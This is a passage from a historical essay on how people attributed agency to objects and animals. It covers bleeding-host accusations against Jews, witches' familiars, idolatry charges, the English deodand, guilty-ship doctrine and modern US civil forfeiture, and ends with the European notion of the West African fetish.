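Europeans also punished people for what they believed an object or animal had done, whereas the courts that hanged pigs punished the animal that had killed. Christians said that consecrated bread bled when Jews stabbed it. English courts heard that cats and toads killed people on a witch's orders. Protestants accused Catholics of praying to painted wood. Charges like these led to thousands of deaths, and they are the strongest evidence from history that attributing agency to things can feed hatred of a group.

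### Bread that bled

In 1215 a Church council declared that the bread and wine of the Mass become the body and blood of Christ. Believers saw the consecrated wafer, called the host, as God in the form of bread rather than as an object with unusual powers. They therefore thought it could suffer and could expose whoever had hurt it.

*Desecration of the Host* (Rubin 1992) describes a story that Christians began telling in the thirteenth century. A Jewish man buys or steals a host and abuses it, either to re-enact the Crucifixion or to mock the idea that bread could be God. The host performs a miracle that gives him away. Christians then kill him, and often his family or the whole local Jewish community. People always told the story as a true event. Rubin calls it "a blueprint for action", because anyone who had grown up with it knew what was supposed to follow.

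The first fully documented accusation comes from Paris in 1290. Klier (2000), reviewing Rubin's book *Gentile Tales*, recounts that the authorities burned the accused man, his family converted, and a chapel went up on the site of his house.

In these stories the host is both the victim and the main witness, and nobody blames it. According to the claim being tested, blame usually falls on a thing first and then spreads to people connected with it, but here it went directly to the Jews.

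### Röttingen, 1298

The worst massacres began in Röttingen, a small town in Franconia. *Röttingen*, a local history from Bavaria's state history museum, retells the legend that a sexton sold the town's Jews a host for ten silver coins. In this telling, they met on Easter night and stabbed the host, and when it bled they threw it in horror into the river Tauber, which turned red. Nuns downstream fished it out, and two fiery lights appeared over the synagogue and the sexton's house. In the version in Schiffer's *Die Hohenlohe und Röttingen*, the Jews crushed the host in a mortar.

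On 20 April 1298, two weeks after Easter, a mob burned the 21 Jews of Röttingen, and others took their houses and goods. A man known as King Rintfleisch, supposedly a nobleman, then led a band from town to town. Most of the lords who might have stopped him were away with their soldiers, fighting over the German throne. Schiffer finds no sign that Röttingen's lord, Kraft von Hohenlohe, tried to protect the Jews there.

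A Jewish memorial book from Nuremberg lists 3,441 dead from 44 towns. Haus der Bayerischen Geschichte reports that 470 of them came from Rothenburg, including 178 children. Jewish Virtual Library's *Rindfleisch* lists massacres in 146 places, so the memorial book is probably incomplete. Clemens and Cluse (2018), in *European Jewry around 1400*, put the total at between four and five thousand. Figures of 20,000 and even 100,000 still circulate, but they far exceed the number of recorded names.

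Some towns refused to join in. A chronicler whom Rubin quotes wrote that the citizens of Regensburg wanted to honour their city, and so forbade anyone to kill Jews without a judgment. Cluse (2001), in the review *Rubin, Gentile Tales*, thinks her book's main advance is showing how often people doubted the story or declined to act on it. He adds that in Colmar, Jews and Christians together fought off an attack during a second wave of massacres in 1336–38. That wave also started in Röttingen, after a rumour that Jews had mocked the host during a procession.

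### A wafer on the doorstep

In 1305 someone found a bloodstained wafer on a Jew's doorstep in Korneuburg, near Vienna, and the citizens killed ten Jews, probably all who lived there. People soon credited the wafer with miracles, so the bishop of Passau ordered an inquiry. Brugger notes in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* that investigators mostly asked the 21 witnesses about the wafer and its miracles, though several described the murders anyway. A local priest later confessed that he had smeared an unconsecrated wafer with blood and put it on the doorstep, but pilgrims kept coming to see it for centuries.

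Other people used these accusations for financial ends. When citizens of St Pölten killed Jews over another host in 1306, Duke Rudolf III of Austria threatened to destroy the town unless it paid him 3,500 pounds. The Jews legally belonged to his treasury, and he had lost taxpayers. In 1338 a bloody wafer outside a Jewish house in Pulkau set off killings in about 30 towns. The citizens of Vienna offered the city's Jews protection, but in return made them cut the maximum interest on loans from eight pence per pound per week to three. The agreement called this reduction a voluntary gift, and one of the rabbis who signed it added "the most ashamed" to his name.

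The priest of Korneuburg knew that his wafer had not bled, and the Viennese were bargaining over interest, so neither had to believe in the miracle. But the priest could start a massacre with a little blood on a wafer only because his neighbours believed that a host could bleed.

### Whether the hatred came first

Hostility to Jews was much older than the story. Crusaders had massacred Jews along the Rhine in 1096, and Christians in Mainz, Munich and Oberwesel accused Jews of ritual murder in the 1280s. Neither the massacres nor the accusations depended on claims that bread had bled. Later killers did not always look for an excuse either. Clemens and Cluse quote a chronicler's blunt report that the people of Nördlingen stabbed all their Jews to death in 1384 and took their goods.

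The historian Gavin Langmuir, whose argument Klier summarises, suggested that Christians told the story because they were unsure about the host. The doctrine was hard to believe because the host looked and tasted like bread, and a wafer that bled under a Jew's knife would confirm it. If Langmuir is right, the accusation came partly from doubt about the host's powers, not simply from faith in them.

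The Reformation provides a rough test of whether Jews were safer once people stopped believing in the bleeding host. Most Protestants rejected the Catholic doctrine of the host, and Klier writes that the accusation of host desecration then died out in much of Germany. Hatred of Jews continued, and in 1543 Martin Luther urged rulers to burn synagogues and destroy Jewish houses. Jews were therefore safer from one charge, but their neighbours still made many others.

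Voigtlaender and Voth (2011), in *Persecution Perpetuated*, tried to measure how long such hatred can last in one place. They studied the massacres of 1348–50, when Christians blamed the Black Death on Jews, whom they falsely accused of poisoning wells. The accusation was of an ordinary human crime, and nobody thought that the wells or the poison acted by themselves, so the study is not about enchanted objects.

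They collected data on more than 1,400 German towns. In 299 of these there was definitely a Jewish community before the plague, and the sources are clear about whether it was attacked. It was in 218, or 73 per cent. Voigtlaender and Voth then looked at six signs of antisemitism in the same towns between 1920 and 1945:

- violent attacks on Jews in the 1920s;
- votes for an antisemitic party in 1924;
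- votes for the Nazi Party in 1928;
- letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*;
- deportations of Jews;
- damage to synagogues in the pogrom of November 1938.

They regressed each on whether the town had massacred its Jews during the plague, controlling for other differences between towns, and also compared towns with neighbours a few kilometres away. Towns with a plague massacre were six times as likely to have attacks in the 1920s, and their Nazi vote in 1928 was one and a half times as high as elsewhere. The first figure rests on only 37 towns with attacks. The link disappeared in towns of the Hanseatic League, which lived by long-distance trade, and in towns that had grown quickly. The published version of *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012) adds that neither political extremism nor a general taste for violence explains the results.

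Voigtlaender and Voth assume that the plague massacres reflected hostility that already existed, rather than causing it. This matters for the question about objects because, if they are right, local hatred could last for nearly six centuries, through long periods when hardly any Jews lived in Germany, without anyone needing to believe in a bleeding wafer.

Local politics and economics also affected where people killed Jews. Finley and Koyama find that plague-era persecution was less intense in places under the emperor or a secular prince. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2019), in *Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, find that where Jews and Christians depended on each other economically, a more severe plague made persecution less likely. This finding is a little hard to reconcile with *Die Pest und die Juden* (2019), which argues that massacres never happened during an outbreak and typically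 came before it. A town that killed Jews before the plague arrived could hardly have been reacting to its own plague deaths, though it may have been reacting to news from elsewhere.

The host story therefore looks more like a pretext for hatred than its origin, but a pretext can still cause deaths. The Christians of Röttingen presumably disliked Jews before the accusation, but they did not burn them until after it, in April 1298.

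### The cat called Sathan

In July 1566 a court at Chelmsford, in Essex, tried three women for witchcraft, and a pamphlet published that year printed their confessions. Elizabeth Francis said her grandmother had given her a white spotted cat called Sathan, which spoke to her in a strange hollow voice. She said she fed it bread, milk and drops of her blood, and that it killed a man who had refused to marry her. After fifteen or sixteen years she gave it to her neighbour Agnes Waterhouse in exchange for a cake. Waterhouse confessed that she had ordered it to kill livestock and her husband, and that she had turned it into a toad because she wanted the wool that lined its pot. The court hanged Waterhouse, sent Francis to prison for a year, and acquitted Waterhouse's daughter Joan.

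People believed that a familiar, a spirit in animal form that served a witch, had far more of a mind than the sow of Savigny. It talked, bargained and expected rewards. Yet the English did not put familiars on trial. They held the witch responsible for what her familiar had done, and crediting it with a mind did not help her escape punishment. From 1604 the law made it a capital crime to employ, feed or reward an evil spirit. In 1645–47 the witch-hunter Matthew Hopkins and his helpers kept suspects awake at night and watched for their familiars to arrive, accepting even a mouse or a fly as one. At least a hundred people were hanged as a result of the hunt.

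In these cases too, suspicion usually started with a person. The historian Alan Macfarlane found that witchcraft accusations in Essex typically followed a quarrel. Often, someone had refused a poor woman food or help and then suffered some misfortune. The cat came into the story later, as the explanation of how she had caused it.

Witches also supposedly harmed people by melting or piercing wax figures of them. This charge was useful in politics. Eleanor Cobham, duchess of Gloucester, was married to the man next in line to the throne, who had powerful enemies. In 1441 she was accused of plotting to kill the young Henry VI with a wax figure. She said the figure was meant to help her have a child. The authorities burned her supposed accomplice, Margery Jourdemayne, and imprisoned the duchess for life.

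### Leeson and Russ on competing churches

Belief in familiars cannot account for the scale of the witch killings in Europe, because familiars were mainly English and England executed relatively few witches. Leeson and Russ (2017), in *Witch Trials*, report a consensus among historians that European courts tried 100,000 to 110,000 people for witchcraft between about 1400 and 1750 and executed about half of them. Roughly three-quarters were women. Leeson and Russ have records of 43,240 of the accused, from 21 countries between 1300 and 1850. Only 1,197 were in England, compared with 16,474 in Germany and 9,796 in Switzerland, where familiars mattered much less.

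Leeson, whose tithe model explains the vermin trials as advertising for the Church's curses, developed a similar theory of witch trials with Russ. Ordinary people had long believed in witches and wanted them prosecuted, but for centuries the Church mostly refused, and in 1258 the pope had to issue a rule to prevent prosecutions. They argue that after the Reformation, Catholic and Protestant clergy competed for the same worshippers, and each side could show its power over the Devil by burning witches. In places such as Spain and Italy, where Catholics had no serious competition, the Church could suppress heretics directly and had little reason to prosecute witches.

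Europe has no good statistics on how many Catholics and Protestants lived in each area, so Leeson and Russ measure competition by battles. They count 424 battles in the wars of religion between 1522 and 1654, and find that each additional one goes with about 8 per cent more people tried for witchcraft. Weather, income and the strength of the state, which other scholars had suggested as causes, mattered little by comparison. The timing also fits, since trials surged after 1550 and declined after the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 fixed which territories belonged to which church.

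The national totals fit much less well:

| Country | People tried per million inhabitants | Battles per million inhabitants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Switzerland | 9,796 | 4.0 |
| Scotland | 5,090 | 45.7 |
| Germany | 1,373 | 8.7 |
| England | 326 | 17.7 |
| Netherlands | 246 | 36.0 |
| Spain | 229 | 0.9 |
| Ireland | 50 | 21.1 |

Switzerland had by far the most trials for its size but only four battles, while the Dutch fought over religion for decades and tried few witches. Leeson and Russ could reply that battles are only a stand-in for competition, and that Swiss Catholics and Protestants competed hard without fighting much. That may well be true, but then battles are a poor measure of competition in the country with the highest rate of trials. Their regressions also use the dates of trials and battles, so the table does not refute them, but it is a reason for caution about the 8 per cent.

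The theory still helps explain what caused the trials, because it separates belief from persecution. Leeson and Russ argue that people believed in witches more or less everywhere, but that authorities varied in their willingness to try them. A belief common in both Spain and Switzerland cannot explain why the Swiss killed thousands and the Spanish almost nobody. The belief was probably necessary for the trials, but they also required courts and clergy with their own motives for acting on it. The trials were not usually a cover for attacking the rival church, since most of the accused belonged to the same church as their prosecutors.

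### The charge of idolatry

Protestants who attacked images thought they were correcting the mistake of treating things as agents. Psalm 115 had already ridiculed other nations' idols, which have mouths but cannot speak and eyes but cannot see, and said that the people who make them become like them. Calling someone an idolater therefore insulted their intelligence as well as their religion.

In April 1538 an agent of Thomas Cromwell, Henry VIII's chief minister, reported to him that five or six hundred pilgrims had come in a single day to a wooden figure of the saint Derfel Gadarn in north Wales, and that people believed the figure could fetch damned souls out of hell. Cromwell had it brought to London, where on 22 May officials used it as fuel to burn John Forest, a friar who denied that the king was head of the Church. According to a story told at the time, there was an old prophecy that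 the figure would set a forest on fire. The government wanted Forest dead because of his views about the king, and it used the statue to present him as a champion of superstition.

Crowds in the Netherlands wrecked hundreds of churches in the summer and autumn of 1566. Protestant image-breakers elsewhere beat statues, cut off their heads or dared them to bleed. It is hard to know what these people believed. Daring a statue to bleed could show onlookers that it couldn't, but someone who thought a statue was just wood would have little reason to behead it.

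Catholics denied the charge. In 1563 the Council of Trent said that they honoured the saints whom images represented, and that the images themselves contained no divinity or power. Many pilgrims probably did expect more of a statue than the council allowed, but accusers could make the charge without finding out what any particular person believed.

Catholics made the same charge against others. In 1562 the Franciscan Diego de Landa discovered that Maya converts in Yucatán still kept images of their gods. Over about three months, friars tortured more than 4,500 people to make them confess and hand over their idols, and an official inquiry later found that 158 had died. Landa burned thousands of images and 27 Maya books.

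This is awkward for the claim being tested, that people should not treat things as agents, because Landa persecuted the Maya for doing so. Like many friars, he believed that the Devil worked through their idols, so he shared some of the belief he punished. The authorities in Spain cleared him, and he returned to Yucatán in 1573 as its bishop.

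## The deodand and the guilty ship: English and American law from the thirteenth century to the present

After a sudden death in England, the coroner, a local officer who kept records for the Crown, summoned a jury of neighbours to view the body and decide how the person had died. If they thought that an animal or object had "moved to the death", they named it and set its value, which the owner had to pay. A sheriff or other official collected the money for the Crown, or for a lord or institution to whom the Crown had granted the right to it. In theory, the king's almoner spent the Crown's share on charity.

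Kirton-Darling, in *Searching for pigeons in the belfry*, traces the first official mention of the deodand to 1275–76, when the custom was clearly already old. Neither that text nor any later statute defined it. Historians still disagree about whether an owner could choose between giving up the object and paying for it.

### Moving and stationary things

Lord Campbell, a former Attorney General who wanted to abolish deodands, summarised the rules for the House of Lords in February 1845. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said that if a man fell to his death while climbing the wheel of a standing waggon, the owner forfeited only the wheel. If the waggon was moving, the owner forfeited the waggon, the horses and the load. If a man fell from his horse into a mill-race and the mill-wheel killed him, the Crown took both the horse and the wheel. Anything fixed to land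 or a building was exempt, and so was a ship at sea, though not one in fresh water. Owners forfeited their property even if they were innocent. Campbell would forfeit his own sword, for example, if a stranger took it without asking and killed someone with it.

In practice, the law was less consistent. Campbell said that a church bell could not be a deodand because it was consecrated, but Ballard (2019) mentions a case from 1716 in which a clapper fell on a man's head and the judge declared the whole bell forfeit because it had been ringing. In another case, two men died after 58 sheep all moved to one end of a boat, and the Crown was entitled to the boat but not the sheep.

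The legal historian Anna Pervukhin, whom Kirton-Darling follows, thinks that juries largely created these rules and that jurists then tried to make sense of them. A Bedfordshire inquest of 1272 shows how much freedom juries had. William le Cupere was working on Cauldwell church when he saw two pigeons in the belfry, climbed in after them and fell through an opening. The jurors declared his ladder a deodand, worth sixpence, although he was no longer on it when he fell. The prior of Cauldwell also had to pay a fine for taking the ladder without permission. Kirton-Darling suspects that the jurors were informally punishing the prior for unsafe premises, which is possible, although sixpence was a small punishment.

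Juries often kept the price down by choosing a small part of the object. When a fulling mill killed William Wanter in 1377, Butler reports, the jurors named only the moving part and valued it at three shillings, and the miller kept his livelihood. Juries could also undervalue the whole object, because officials found it easier to collect the price than to carry the object off. But in 1285 the earl of Lincoln made off with his own horse, a deodand worth 40 marks, and ended up owing the king its full value and a fine. Officials sometimes took a cargo of wool, cheese or grain along with the cart. In 1381 the Commons complained that the risk of forfeiture discouraged men from building ships and would "destroy the fleet forever". Shipowners had good reason to exaggerate, but nobody in these disputes thought that the deodand protected them.

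The deodand also had a religious purpose. Hockstad (2023), in *Religious Reformation and the Law of Unnatural Death in England*, connects it with the fear that sudden death would leave a soul unprepared. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought the money had originally paid for masses to help such souls. Protestants abolished those masses in the sixteenth century, but the Crown kept collecting deodands for another three hundred years. Hockstad points out that people still feared sudden death after their theology changed, though the income was also a reason to keep collecting.

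Kirton-Darling points out that the object was never a defendant, unlike the animals tried on the continent. The jury was there to explain a death, and it could finish without naming a deodand.

### Steam engines and angry juries

The legal historian Sutton found valuable deodands in eighteenth-century Yorkshire, although deodands are usually said to have faded after the Middle Ages and revived with the railways. The sums rose in the 1830s. The first recorded railway deodand, in April 1833, was £2 on a wagon and its load of sand, after a train of three such wagons killed a girl named Jane Hazell. In 1835, the swell from the steamship *City of Aberdeen* capsized a boat and drowned a man, and The Spectator reported that the jury set a deodand of £60 on the ship. In 1838, the boiler of the Hull steamer *Victoria* exploded and nine people died. The jury called the boilers unsafe and their plates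 too thin, and The Spectator reported a deodand of £1,500.

By then some juries were openly using the deodand to punish or warn owners. One jury imposed a deodand of £10 on a steam-carriage after a fatal accident, and explained in The Spectator that it "disapproved, as dangerous," of such vehicles on common roads.

These juries blamed people, as the 1840 inquest at Harrow shows. Two engines running together on the London and Birmingham Railway had failed to stop for a red light and hit a third, which its driver had left standing on the line. The collision killed Joseph Simpson, who was driving the first engine, and William Dawson. Simpson's stoker testified that he always drove too fast and had once run over a red signal board. According to The Spectator, the jury found Simpson guilty of murdering Dawson and imposed a deodand of £2,000 on the two engines and their tenders. It then read out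 a statement blaming the directors for employing such a reckless man and for issuing printed instructions to workers who could not read. An agent attended the inquest and claimed the £2,000 for the lord of the manor.

The jurors never mistook the engines for the culprits. They priced the engines because they had no other way to make the company pay.

The coroner at Harrow was Thomas Wakley, a radical member of Parliament and the founder of the medical journal *The Lancet*. He expected the company to challenge the award, so he had several lawyers, including the Attorney General, check the paperwork. One said that it "would hold water", but the Court of Queen's Bench threw it out. According to Hansard, Wakley told the Commons that the judges had treated it as almost worse than waste paper.

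Campbell's account of the law suggests why such awards failed. A deodand was not a punishment, and it did not apply where someone's negligence amounted to manslaughter or murder. In those cases the jury was supposed to accuse the negligent person. A jury that wrote down why a company deserved to pay therefore gave the judges grounds to cancel the payment. In the ten years before 1845, the judges almost always did so.

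The Sonning accident ended in the same way. Early on 24 December 1841, a Great Western luggage train ran into a landslip near Reading. The heavy goods waggons crushed the passenger carriages ahead of them against the front of the train. Eight people died there and a ninth in hospital. Histories give the deodand as either £1,000 or £1,100 because there were two inquests. The first jury imposed £1,000 for the eight deaths, and the second added £100 for the man who died later.

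The first jury blamed the company for putting passengers so close to the engine and for not keeping a proper watch on the cutting. The company's engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, replied that the front was the safest place, because other trains sometimes ran into the back of luggage trains. Newspapers reported that the lord of the manor, Robert Palmer, would give £100 to the friends of each person killed, but he denied promising this. The courts overturned both awards. Kirton-Darling, citing Sutton's study of the company's accounts, says Great Western apparently paid Palmer nothing, though it paid hospital bills for the injured.

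Victims' families had no right to benefit from a deodand, but some did. In 1825 the widow of a hairdresser received the £50 deodand set on the coach and horses that had run him over, and a labourer's widow received £10 for the cask of ginger he was carrying when he fell down a hole. In 1833 a jury apparently got a shipowner to support a dead man's widow by threatening to impose a deodand.

### Why Parliament abolished it

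Since a ruling of 1808, English courts had refused to let relatives sue over a death. A passenger who broke a leg through a railway's negligence could claim damages, but if he died his family could claim nothing. According to Hansard, Campbell teased the Lord Chancellor that a railway would be very sorry if he broke a limb but would not care "one farthing" if he died.

Campbell promoted two bills together, one to abolish deodands and one to let families claim compensation. According to Hansard, he had said in 1845 that he would hardly dare to abolish deodands without putting some other check on negligence in their place. Lord Denman, the Lord Chief Justice, thought the deodand barbarous and absurd. He also called it the only existing protection against deaths from reckless conduct, although his own court had been striking down the large awards.

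In the final Commons debate, in August 1846, James Stuart Wortley warned that the poor would lose a cheap form of compensation and might be able to sue only a railway servant who could pay nothing. Hansard's *House Of Commons* records the reply that a deodand depended on the value of the object, not on the harm it had done. Wortley's motion for a committee of inquiry lost by 51 votes to 6. The deodand ended on 18 August, and the compensation act took effect eight days later.

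Butler credits abolition largely to railway companies tired of these awards, and the historian Elisabeth Cawthon found signs that they lobbied behind the scenes. The parliamentary record makes this less certain. According to Hansard, Campbell expected the companies to oppose his bills and had heard that one of them could muster eighty votes. The companies also had less to gain from abolition than it seems, since judges were already quashing nearly every large award. But Campbell was speaking about both bills, and a company could have wanted deodands abolished while fearing compensation claims.

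William Pietz, whom Ballard quotes, explains abolition more broadly, as one of several changes in the 1840s that adapted the law to capitalist enterprise. The reformers called the deodand an absurd relic, but that doesn't explain the timing, since it had been absurd for a long time. Kirton-Darling has a better explanation. Parliament could have kept the deodand and given the money to the victim's family, as a legal magazine suggested in 1841, but it would not trust juries with that much discretion. This fits Campbell's view that jurors were too "inflamed" by the sight of a body to judge fairly. It is also consistent with the railways having played a part, since the juries were angry at them.

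The new act helped fewer families than Campbell had hoped. It covered only certain relatives, courts limited damages to financial loss, and the claim had to go through the dead person's estate, which the poorest families could rarely manage. Judges also held that workers had accepted the dangers of a job by taking it. A mines inspector wrote in 1853 that, however gross the neglect, "all interests are arrayed against the survivors". Many employers still paid nothing after the law stopped putting a value on engines and made liability depend on a person's negligence.

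### Ships as defendants

American courts mostly did without the deodand. Hockstad quotes a Tennessee judge who wrote in 1916 that it was too repugnant ever to have become American common law. Hockstad says the judge was wrong, citing the Supreme Court's decision in *The Malek Adhel* (1844). That decision did treat a ship as an offender, but it is poor evidence of a deodand because it rested on a piracy statute and maritime law.

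An in rem action is a lawsuit against a thing. It is useful at sea because a ship's owners may live abroad, beyond the court's reach, while the ship is in the harbour. Justice Joseph Story explained the theory in *The Palmyra* (1827). An American warship had captured an armed Spanish vessel on suspicion of piracy, and the owner's side argued that no court could condemn the vessel until someone had been convicted. Story answered that no conviction was necessary, because "the offence is attached primarily to the thing". The Court nevertheless returned the ship, but it reversed a lower court's award of damages for the capture.

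The captain of the *Malek Adhel* left New York for Mexico in 1840 and attacked other ships on the way, without the owners' knowledge or approval. Justice Story upheld the forfeiture of the ship, though the owners recovered the cargo. He called her the "guilty instrument" and said that the owners' conduct was irrelevant, but he also argued on practical grounds that seizing the ship was the only adequate way to suppress such crimes or secure payment for the victims. He quoted an earlier opinion in which Chief Justice John Marshall had conceded that inanimate matter can commit no offence, and that a ship acts through her crew and master, so both judges knew that the ship's guilt was a fiction.

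### Holmes on early liability

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, thought the fiction had once been a real belief. In *The Common Law* (1881) he argued that liability began with revenge. People wanted to punish whatever had visibly hurt them, and even a civilised man kicks the door that pinches his finger. An owner who wanted to keep his ox or slave could buy off the victim. Being allowed to pay began as a favour to the owner, then became customary, and finally became a duty. Judges forgot the original reason and invented sensible policies to justify the inherited rule.

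Holmes thought that a moving object seems more alive than a still one, and he used the deodand as evidence. Ships seemed to him the most alive of all. He imagined a leased ship causing a collision while its owner had no control over it. The owner owes nothing personally, but a court can still sell his ship to pay for the damage. By contrast, nobody would seize a stable-keeper's horse and wagon because a customer had driven them carelessly. The usual explanation for the rule about ships is that the ship may be the only security against a foreign owner. Holmes accepted that this had helped the rule survive, but he did not think it was the rule's origin.

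His theory is ingenious and accounts well for rules that outlive their purpose, but the order of events it proposes is doubtful. The Mesopotamian goring-ox laws, which scholars found only later, show that a duty to pay did not have to grow out of revenge on the animal. Attacks on shipping were also still a practical problem in 1844, so Story was not inventing a policy for a rule that no longer had one.

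### From yachts to cars

The Supreme Court compared American forfeiture with the deodand in 1921, in a case about a car. A dealer had sold it on credit, and the buyer used it to carry untaxed liquor. The Court let the government take the car from the innocent dealer. It explained that Congress enlisted owners in enforcing the law by ascribing to their property "a certain personality, a power of complicity and guilt". The Court was openly describing the attribution of agency to an object, which was meant to make owners more careful about whom they trusted.

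*Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974) concerned a yacht worth $19,800 that Puerto Rican authorities had seized after finding marijuana on board. The leasing company had not known about the drugs, and learned of the seizure only when it tried to repossess the yacht for unpaid rent. Justice William Brennan traced the idea of guilty property from Exodus through the deodand to customs law, though he acknowledged that the deodand itself had not become part of American common law. The Court upheld the forfeiture, partly because the risk of losing property might make leasing companies more careful. Brennan suggested that the Constitution might protect an owner who had done everything reasonable to prevent the crime.

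The Court did not apply that suggestion in *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996). Detroit police had caught Tina Bennis's husband with a prostitute in a car that the couple owned jointly and had bought for $600, and Michigan took the car. The Court relied on *The Palmyra*, *The Malek Adhel* and the cases that followed them to rule, five to four, that she had no constitutional right to compensation for her share. Justice Clarence Thomas voted with the majority but warned that forfeiture could become "a roulette wheel employed to raise revenue from innocent but hapless owners".

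Story had defended a harsh rule as the only adequate way to suppress attacks at sea or compensate the victims. Michigan, by contrast, could simply punish Bennis's husband, but the old fiction of guilty property still provided a reason to ignore her innocence.

*Culley v. Marshall* (2024) concerned delays in forfeiture cases. Two Alabama women had lent their cars to other people, and police seized the cars after finding drugs. Both women recovered them as innocent owners, but only after more than a year. They argued that they should have had an early hearing on whether the state could hold the cars in the meantime. The Court ruled against them six to three, holding that the Constitution requires a timely forfeiture hearing but not a separate preliminary one.

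### Who loses property now

In a civil forfeiture today, the government sues the property, which is why cases have names like *United States v. $124,700 in U.S. Currency*. It does not have to convict or even charge the owner. Under a federal reform of 2000, the government must show that the property was probably connected with a crime. The owner can then keep it by proving their own innocence. Owners usually have to hire their own lawyer, and may have only 35 days to file the first claim. If nobody files one, an agency can often keep the property without going before a judge. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2017 that the Drug Enforcement Administration had seized more than $4 billion in cash in the previous decade, and that about four-fifths of it was forfeited this way.

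The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against civil forfeiture, counted at least $68.8 billion that states and the federal government took through forfeiture between 2000 and 2019, including property taken from convicted criminals. The true total is higher because many states keep poor records. In the 21 states with usable figures, half of all cash forfeitures were for less than about $1,300, which is often less than a lawyer would charge to contest one. In most states, police and prosecutors may keep some or all of the proceeds.

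There are no good national figures on the race or income of the people who lose property. In 2021 the institute published a survey of about 400 people whose property the Philadelphia authorities had taken. About two-thirds were Black, a much larger share than in the city as a whole, and only about a quarter had been convicted of anything or pleaded guilty. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the people surveyed belonged to a class action the institute had brought and Philadelphia's programme was notorious. Treating cash as guilty leaves anyone the police already suspect with fewer protections than a criminal defendant would have, but the survey doesn't suggest that it makes police suspicious of Black people.

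The deodand is therefore strong evidence against the idea that blaming a thing always lets people escape responsibility. Owners paid for centuries, and at Harrow and Sonning the jurors imposed deodands on engines to penalize companies that the victims' families could not sue. Judges let the companies escape by insisting that a deodand was not a punishment for negligence. Civil forfeiture rests on a similar fiction, but officials can use it to take property from people who did nothing wrong. Legislatures can remove that power without settling whether a car can be guilty. North Carolina, New Mexico, Nebraska and Maine have largely done so by generally requiring a criminal conviction before the state can keep someone's property.

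## Fetishism and animism: how Europeans ranked peoples by their beliefs about things, 1600 to the present

European merchants began to call West Africans irrational for believing that objects had powers while European courts were still hanging pigs. The merchants called such an object a "fetish". Philosophers later ranked fetish worship as the lowest stage of religion, and anthropologists replaced it with a broader first stage called animism. Those who spread this prejudice against people who supposedly saw agency in things prided themselves on knowing better.

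### A word from the Guinea trade

*The Problem of the Fetish, II* (Pietz, 1987) traces the word "fetish" to the Latin *facticius*, "manufactured", which the Roman writer Pliny also used for the fake colour of doctored salt. In medieval Portugal a *feitiço* was a magical charm, and a royal edict of 1385 banned such charms in Lisbon. Portuguese sailors reached the Senegal River in the 1430s and came to use the same word for small objects that West Africans wore on their bodies. Pietz thinks nobody had previously used a word for witchcraft to describe a whole people's religion.

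By about 1600 traders on the coast were using a pidgin form, *fetisso*, for charms, gods and oaths alike. These objects could also show a person's allegiance. In 1625 André Donelha, a trader from Cape Verde, wrote about meeting Gaspar Vaz in a town on the Gambia River. Vaz was an African tailor whom Donelha knew as a neighbour's slave. He was wearing Muslim dress and amulets because he expected to inherit from his uncle, the local lord. When Donelha said this distressed him, Vaz took off his smock and showed him a rosary underneath. Vaz then interpreted for Donelha and got him local prices.

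Merchants came mainly for gold, which they bought with cloth, brass rings and shells. The Venetian Alvise Cadamosto, who sailed to the Gambia in the 1450s, was puzzled that people there prized gold more than Europeans did, yet sold it for things he thought nearly worthless. Both sides may have been trading sensibly, each giving up what it could easily replace for something it could not. But the merchants, who made huge profits this way, decided that Africans could not tell valuable things from trifles. They later said the same about African religion. Pieter de Marees, whose Dutch account of 1602 brought the word *fetisso* into northern Europe, called the sacred objects trifles and children's toys.

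Pietz argues that these two complaints became a single theory. Africans supposedly misjudged the value of goods because they misunderstood causes, and they misunderstood causes because they treated things as persons. The evidence was thin, and Europeans had comparable practices. Cadamosto reported that Africans took the portholes in his ship's bows for eyes, but Mediterranean sailors had painted eyes on their bows since antiquity. Less than twenty years after his voyage, the authorities in Basel burned a cock for laying an egg.

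The Africans whom merchants described often seem shrewd. Willem Bosman, a senior Dutch merchant at Elmina in what is now Ghana, published an influential description of the coast in 1704. He complained that sellers mixed their gold with "fetiches", small cast ornaments that might be a third or even half silver and copper. If he refused these, some sellers took back their pure gold as well, so they clearly knew what gold was worth.

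People also used fetishes to make contracts. Someone taking an oath drank a potion and asked the fetish to kill them if they broke their word. Bosman noticed that, because priests could release people from these oaths, some people had begun to make the priest drink first and swear not to release anyone unless all parties agreed. Europeans grumbled about these ceremonies but took part in them, sometimes using a Bible as the fetish. A slave-ship captain named Shurley gave his captives English beer made bitter with aloes, had them swear on it not to swim ashore, and then took off their irons.

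Graeber (2005), in *Fetishism as social creativity*, sees fetishes as a way for people with almost nothing in common to make and enforce agreements. He admires Pietz's account but also criticises it, and thinks the Africans who used these objects were surprisingly aware that people had made them. Pietz set aside what West Africans believed because he was writing the history of a European idea, so his work is much better evidence of what merchants thought than of whether they were right.

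Bosman's best-known evidence came from a man in Ouidah, a slaving port in what is now Benin. Asked how many gods his people had, the man laughed and said nobody could count them. He said that anyone starting an important venture went outdoors and took the first thing he met as a god, perhaps a dog, a stone or a piece of wood. If the venture failed, he threw the god away. But Bosman added that the man had lived among the French when he was young and that the man privately thought his neighbours' gods ridiculous. *The Problem of the Fetish, I* (Pietz, 1985) recounts the anthropologist R. S. Rattray's 1923 complaint that such a man was a poor guide to a religion he had left behind.

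### From de Brosses to Hegel

The French magistrate Charles de Brosses coined the word *fétichisme* in 1757 and published a book on the subject in 1760. He argued that the ancient Egyptians had worshipped animals as West Africans worshipped fetishes, without any hidden philosophy, and that every nation except the Hebrews had begun with such worship. His theory gave Europeans and Africans the same beginnings, but it treated living Africans as examples of humanity's childhood. Green, in *Fetishism, The Study Of Religion, And The Colonial Imagination*, lists Hegel, Marx and Freud among the thinkers who drew on the book. In the same period the naturalist Carl Linnaeus wrote that law governed Europeans and caprice governed Africans.

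In *The Philosophy of History*, based on lectures he gave in Berlin between 1822 and 1831, G. W. F. Hegel claimed that Africans make a fetish of "the first thing that comes in their way", which is almost what Bosman's informant had said. If the rains failed, Hegel said, they beat or destroyed the fetish and made another. The merchants had complained that Africans gave objects too much power, but Hegel complained that they gave the fetish no independence and so never learned to respect anything above their own will. If opposite descriptions led to the same low ranking, the contempt for Africans probably did not depend on either of them.

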